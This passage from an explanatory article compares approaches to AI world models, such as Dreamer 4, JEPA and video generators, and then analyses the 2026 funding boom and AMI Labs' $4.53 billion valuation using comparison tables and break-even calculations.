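The approach has worked on more than one game. Wang and colleagues report that the previous version, DreamerV3, trained stably in over 150 environments without anyone adjusting its settings, and that a related system learned on a physical robot. Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4, thinks the method will solve the central problem of robotics once there is enough data and computing power. He says its main gap is in predicting events over long periods as well as in the next instant. Minecraft is a relatively easy place to start because its world consists of blocks that follow a few fixed rules.

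### Controlling a machine and generating a video

LeCun objects that controlling a system differs from generating video. A controller has to predict which future follows from which action, while a video only has to show a plausible future. The controller also doesn't need most of the detail in the picture.

Wang and colleagues give a technical reason for the difference. Generative models sample from what usually comes next in their training videos instead of calculating what physics requires. The survey lists objects that vanish without cause, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different results at different times.

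Even a video model that generated every outcome with the correct probability would be an inefficient planner. Suppose one grip holds a wet glass 80% of the time and another holds it 60% of the time. If the planner generates one video of each, the better grip holds and the worse one slips in only 32% of cases. The opposite happens in 12%, and in the other 56% both grips hold or both slip. With 50 videos of each, the planner would choose correctly about 98% of the time, but each decision would require 100 videos. A predictor that works with embeddings can run each trial with much less computation, but most JEPAs give a single prediction without probabilities.

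Hafner disputes that heavy compression is an advantage. He said that people want a powerful representation of the world, and that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. So he and LeCun agree that an agent shouldn't plan in pixels, but disagree about whether reconstructing pixels is a good way to learn the abstract space.

Li argues that the different kinds of model are merging. A system needs much the same knowledge of a cup to draw it from any angle, simulate pushing it, or plan how to grasp it. She points to robotics research in which a trained video generator becomes the core of a system that predicts both the future and the action to take. Wang and colleagues cite one example, Cosmos Policy, which builds on Nvidia's video model and outputs actions. But Li also concedes much of LeCun's point, writing that models built for visual appeal can't be trusted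 to train a robot.

Dreamer 4 learned from pixels and can control a game character, so it is a counterexample to the strong form of LeCun's objection. His weaker claim, that networks learn more that is useful for control by predicting embeddings, has some support from the test in which V-JEPA 2.1 far outperformed an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. Randall Balestriero, who has developed JEPA models with LeCun, told 蒋's source that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstracted information is useful.

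Safety limits are also hard to apply to both kinds of model, because only 6 of the 163 systems in Wang and colleagues' survey let a program read the state of an object or a physical quantity while the model runs.

### What counts as a world model

The rival definitions of a world model cover different systems. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, an Associated Press article (O'Brien, 2026), quotes LeCun as saying on a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Genie 3 predicts what a player will see after a key press, so it arguably meets the first half of this definition, but it has no agent that would consult the prediction before acting. For that reason, 蒋 calls it a video-game simulator and Marble a 3D video generator, regardless of how their makers describe them.

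Li sorts world models by output. Renderers produce pictures for people, simulators produce the state of a world, and planners produce actions. She counts vision-language-action models as planners, although most of them don't predict the consequences of actions and so would fail LeCun's test for a world model. LeCun's version computes the next state from the present state and an action. It resembles Li's simulator, except that people can't directly read the state it produces.

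Her complaint about planners also applies to the evidence for JEPA. She writes that almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the past two years took place in constrained laboratories, with few objects and short tasks.

### LeBrun's forecast and the money raised

At the launch in March 2026, Alexandre LeBrun told TechCrunch, "In six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." Some writers credit LeCun with this forecast instead. In *The AI Startup That Raised $1B While Betting Against Generative AI*, Bhargava writes that LeCun believed every AI company would be talking about world modelling in six months, but does not quote him. LeCun later said on the same podcast, "World model is quickly becoming a buzzword."

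LeBrun's forecast extended an existing trend. In December 2025, when the video company Runway released a model that predicts frame by frame, *Runway releases its first world model* (Mehta and Bellan, 2025) described the company as joining a growing number of others in a race. The forecast also made AMI Labs look good, since it implied that later entrants would be imitators.

By 10 September 2026, when the six months ended, at least six companies had attracted money or a new valuation for work on world models or related tools.

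- May: Reactor, which develops software to run world models faster and more cheaply, announced a Series A round. With an addition in October, its total funding reached $74 million, according to Shao.
- 17 June: Odyssey raised $310 million, as Dotson reported in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026).
- 22 June: Manifold AI, a year-old Chinese company, raised hundreds of millions of yuan. The headline of Gasgoo's *Jumps to World Model Unicorn in One Year!* (2026) shows how the press was using the term.
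- 2 July: Tripo AI raised another $150 million for 3D and world models, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Tripo AI secures additional $150M in funding*.
- 6 July: A Cambridge company that licenses video-game data for training raised £7 million. It had put the label in its name, as the headline *Worldmodeldata raises £7M to train AI on video games* (Dina, 2026) makes plain.
- 23 July: Psibot, a Shanghai robotics company, reached a valuation of $1.48 billion, which Dina covered in *China's Psibot hits $1.48bn betting on 'world models'* (2026).

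Odyssey and Tripo AI together raised $460 million, less than half of AMI Labs' round. O'Brien names three more companies that the venture capital firm Kindred Ventures was backing in June as part of its interest in world models. Overworld builds video-game worlds, Causal Labs predicts the weather, and Extropic designs chips.

The forecast was plainly wrong about "every company". On 28 September, Oreskovic (2026) still described OpenAI and Anthropic as builders of large language models and contrasted their approach with world models in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*. He put Google in the same group, although it works on both. Some companies close to the field also didn't use the "world model" label. Enigma raised $71 million in July for robot software that it calls "foundation models", according to SiliconANGLE's *Enigma raises $71M to develop foundation models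 for robots* (2026). Ineffable Intelligence, Prometheus and Discovery Loop have each raised more than AMI Labs since March, and press accounts of all three describe aims other than building world models.

LeBrun was right that the term "world model" would attract money and lose precision. By summer it covered a games studio, a weather forecaster, a chip designer and a seller of training data. Li called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI".

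His suggestion about motive is harder to test, because a list of world-model companies would include both founders who had worked on the technology for years and a company that had only changed its slogan. Emulate, for example, started only in August, but its founders came from Google DeepMind's world-model team. A week after the forecast's deadline, they were in talks to raise up to $700 million, though the terms were not yet final, as Dina reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (2026).

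The largest sums since then have come from acquisitions. On 28 September, the chip maker AMD agreed to acquire World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, with Li becoming its chief scientist. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved. In November, Amazon bought Decart's technology and hired its founders in a deal worth about $7.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn*). Decart's models include Oasis, for testing robots and self-driving cars, and Lucy, for editing live video (The Straits Times, 2026, *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion*). AMI Labs also wants to sell to makers of robots and cars, and may have to compete with AMD and Amazon for them.

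## Reactions to the valuation

AMI Labs was less than three months old when investors valued it at $4.53 billion, including the money they were putting in. Few named people have publicly argued about that price in detail, because most commentary is about the science. Anonymous Slashdot readers disagreed about both the price and the science. One attributed the excitement about AI to "the bubble and speculation", while another was glad that someone was working on something other than "glorified sentence-completion".

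Patience, an analyst at the advisory firm Futurum, published the most detailed assessment, *Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round* (2026), three days after the announcement. He argued that investors were paying mainly for scientific credibility and "long-term option value", and thought this reasonable. An option is valuable because its owner can lose only what they paid for it but may gain many times as much. Futurum does business with many technology companies, including some that Patience discusses, though he owns no shares in them.

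### Why the price might be fair

Patience calls the expertise of AMI Labs' leaders "genuinely unusual" for such a young, small company. He also thinks the founders chose their investors carefully and that the round was not a rush to follow a trend. Several of those investors already knew the founders, which may have mattered as much as careful selection.

The price also depends on whether factories and hospitals need something that language models can't provide. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for video or industrial sensor data. This is an exaggeration, since robots built on language models have tidied kitchens they had never seen. But a hospital or refinery can't accept invented facts, and might pay a lot for a system that doesn't produce them. Patience agrees that there is good evidence of language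 models' faults, but is less sure that world models cure them. He thinks world models may only replace those faults with others, such as trouble in unfamiliar environments. LeWorldModel's failures when researchers changed the background colour support his caution.

Another argument is that somebody should fund an alternative while most money follows one method. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun made this argument at the VivaTech conference in Paris, where he said the big labs hire each other's engineers and compete on the same tests, so none of them can risk trying anything different. The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, published a similar warning on its blog in January, before the round. The post argued that much AI spending is tied to language models even though the next phase of AI will probably look different, which raises the risk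 of putting capital in the wrong place. It drew on LeCun's views, so it isn't independent support for them.

French officials have welcomed AMI Labs mainly as a national success. President Macron and the economy ministry both praised it without commenting on whether $3.5 billion was the right price. Patience makes the European argument in commercial terms, saying that some governments and companies want AI that doesn't depend on American cloud providers. He also points out that a European lab using Nvidia's chips still depends on the United States.

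Europeans who want a leading AI company of their own also have a larger candidate than AMI Labs. In September 2026, the French company Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, the largest round ever for a European technology company, according to *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026). Mistral builds language models, and customers who only want a European supplier can already buy from it. Being European therefore adds to AMI Labs' value mostly if LeCun's method works.

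### No product, no revenue and a much smaller budget

AMI Labs had not yet launched when its $3.5 billion target valuation became public in December 2025. Smith wrote that such a valuation for a company without revenue had increased worries about an AI bubble. He compared it with the valuations of two European companies that already had products: Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators and was valued at $4 billion, and Quantexa, which sells software that helps banks detect financial crime and was valued at $2.6 billion.

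Capacity reported in March that AMI Labs had no product, no revenue and "no near-term prospect of either". The company had been open about this. Digital Journal's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding* reported that LeCun told AFP the first year would be for research and development, and that talks with corporate partners could take place within six to 12 months. The lack of sales by December 2026 therefore fits that plan, but it means the investors' main evidence is still the research.

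LeCun published that research programme in 2022, and nobody has yet built a commercial product on it comparable to a chatbot. Language models reached the market a little faster. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, three years after researchers at Google introduced the transformer, while JEPA had been public for almost four years by March 2026. The delay is not damning, especially for a technology that has to work with physical machines, but investors were not unusually early.

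AMI Labs also has far less money than the largest labs. OpenAI secured $110 billion from investors including Amazon and Nvidia, according to *Yann LeCun's AI Startup AMI Labs Raises Over $1 Billion* by ottomengis. That is more than 100 times AMI Labs' round. The gap matters less while the company runs small experiments, because a model like LeWorldModel trains on a single GPU. It would matter much more if a universal world model needed as much computing power as a leading language model.

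The larger labs could also copy the method. Patience warns that if companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic speed up their own work on world models, AMI Labs' architecture will set it apart for much less time. AMI Labs has promised to publish its research, which makes copying easier. Google could earn most of the profit from world models even if LeCun is completely right about them.

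Some sceptics doubt that language models will leave a gap for world models to fill. Improve the News' *Yann LeCun's AI Startup Raises $1B Seed Round With $3.5B Valuation* (2026) summarises their view without naming any of them. They argue that engineers are already reducing language models' faults by training them on images and sound as well as text, using artificially generated data, and having them reason step by step. The AI proofs and the freelance work that agents completed in 2026 strengthen this argument for tasks done on a computer, but they are weaker evidence about a furnace or a robot arm.

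LeCun himself told CNBC in June that OpenAI and Anthropic risked a "big bubble explosion" unless they cut their costs or raised their prices, because investors are in effect paying for part of their customers' use, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic*. The warning is awkward for AMI Labs, whose investors pay for everything. A crash would hurt its rivals and make engineers and chips cheaper, but it could also leave nobody willing to fund AMI Labs' next round. Patience says that research labs that have raised money on this scale, such as DeepMind before Google bought it, have generally needed either a very rich patron or a clear route to revenue.

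### What other labs' prices prove

Investors have paid similar or higher prices for other young AI labs. Patience lists World Labs and Thinking Machines Lab. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers a San Francisco company trying to train AI with less data and computing power. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) covers another San Francisco lab, whose chief executive came from Google DeepMind. The last column of the table shows the money raised divided by the valuation, which slightly overstates the share sold if a reported valuation was pre-money.

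| Company and date | Raised | Valuation | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs, 2024 | $230 million | $1 billion | 23% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, mid-2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 17% |
| Flapping Airplanes, January 2026 | $180 million | About $1.5 billion | 12% |
| AMI Labs, March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion | 23% |
| Ineffable Intelligence, April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 22% |
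| Mirendil, June 2026 | $200 million | About $1 billion | 20% |
| Flapping Airplanes, October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion | 17% |

The valuations differ by a factor of 12, but the share sold is always between 12% and 23%. This suggests a young lab's valuation depends heavily on how much money it is trying to raise. If the founders are willing to sell about a fifth of the company and need $1 billion for chips and staff, the valuation has to be about $5 billion. A lab with equally good ideas but cheaper experiments would get a lower valuation.

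AMI Labs' investors therefore paid a normal price for this kind of company, and much less than the early investors in Thinking Machines Lab did. That doesn't show the price was right, because similar companies may all be overpriced.

Later prices are somewhat better evidence. AMD has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, about eight times its launch valuation. Early investors' gain will be smaller than that, because World Labs sold more shares in between. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled in nine months, although it still had no product. Mirendil raised $1 billion in November without disclosing its valuation, but Rojas cites September reports that it was discussing a valuation of $5 billion.

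Only the AMD deal involves a buyer that wants to run the business, but it is a limited guide to AMI Labs because World Labs had products to sell. The other increases show what the next group of investors would pay, and those investors may share the first group's mistakes. Companies that lose value tend to avoid raising money if they can, so published figures come mostly from companies that are doing well.

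### How likely success has to be

A simple calculation gives the chance of success at which an investor breaks even on average:

break-even chance = price paid for the whole company ÷ (value if it succeeds × share kept)

Suppose success means a company worth $100 billion, failure leaves nothing, and later rounds halve the early shareholders' stakes. Three later rounds that each sold 20% of the company would do this, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. For AMI Labs, the result is

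$4.53 billion ÷ ($100 billion × 0.5) ≈ 9.1%

An investor who put in $10 million would own 0.22% of the company at first and 0.11% after the later rounds. If the company succeeded, that stake would be worth about $110 million, or 11 times the investment. With a one-in-11 chance of success, the investor would break even on average, before any allowance for the wait.

These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot when they do. Each row below changes one thing from the basic case.

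| Assumption changed | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| None (the basic case) | 9.1% |
| Success is worth $500 billion | 1.8% |
| Success is worth $50 billion | 18.1% |
| Success is worth as much as Mistral, about $24 billion | 38% |
| Early shareholders keep 30% of their stake | 15.1% |
| Investors want 10% a year for eight years | 19.4% |
| Investors want 20% a year for eight years | 39.0% |
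| There is also a 20% chance of selling early for $8.2 billion | 5.8% |

The Mistral row shows how ambitious the basic case is. To be worth $100 billion, AMI Labs would have to become about four times as valuable as Mistral, which is three years old, sells products and has just completed a record round.

The length of the wait has one of the biggest effects on the required chance of success. A venture capital investor might want a return of 20% a year from such a risky company, which means $10 million has to become $43 million after eight years. The required chance of success then rises from 9.1% to 39%. LeCun estimates that fairly universal systems will take three to five years, and the company would still have to build a business around them, so a long wait is likely.

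The last row improves the outlook for investors by assuming a one-in-five chance that AMI Labs sells itself for the price of World Labs before any later round. Such a sale would return 1.8 times their money even if nobody had proved that the architecture works. A large company might pay that much for the researchers alone. Amazon's deal with Decart was partly for its researchers.

Even the basic 9.1% is harder to reach than it sounds, because several things have to go right together. If there is a 40% chance that the architecture works on a large scale, a 45% chance that AMI Labs then leads the market instead of a rival that copied it, and a 50% chance that the market can support a $100 billion company, the combined chance is 9%. People can reach very different conclusions about the price without holding an extreme view on any one question. Someone who put all three chances at 60% would get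 21.6% and think the shares a bargain, while someone who put all three at 30% would get 2.7% and think them far too expensive.

A fund that also owns shares in language-model companies might accept worse odds. Suppose it has $1 billion in such companies and would lose half of that if world models replaced language models. The $10 million stake in AMI Labs would then pay about $110 million, covering more than a fifth of the $500 million loss. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, although on average they pay in more than they get back. The protection fails if a rival's world model replaces language models, or if a general AI crash wipes out both investments.

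### No new valuation by December 2026

There appear to have been no reports by early December 2026 of a later AMI Labs funding round, talks about one, or a changed valuation. Sacra's profile lists only the March round, at a post-money valuation of about $4.5 billion, and Stanciuc still cited that round in October. The company has little need to raise money yet, since even a large training programme would probably not have used up the money from the first round.

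Investors have been discussing very different valuations for companies in related fields. General Intuition, which works with video-game clips, was reportedly in talks in June to raise $300 million at a $2 billion valuation (Riley, 2026, *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M*). In October, Physical Intelligence, which also had no revenue, was reportedly in talks at about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). That would be more than four times AMI Labs' valuation. Physical Intelligence builds robot software on top of language models, the approach LeCun rejects, and some investors evidently think this is the better way to make robots useful.

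Figures from funding talks can change, and press reports of them can be wrong. In early September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that the outlet soon raised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, but many other publications kept repeating the first number. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, which had been briefing its own backers. By then Thinking Machines Lab had language models and a paid training service, so its valuation was no longer based only on a research plan.

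Patience expects AMI Labs' Series A, whenever it comes, to be the first real market test of whether its research has earned commercial credibility.
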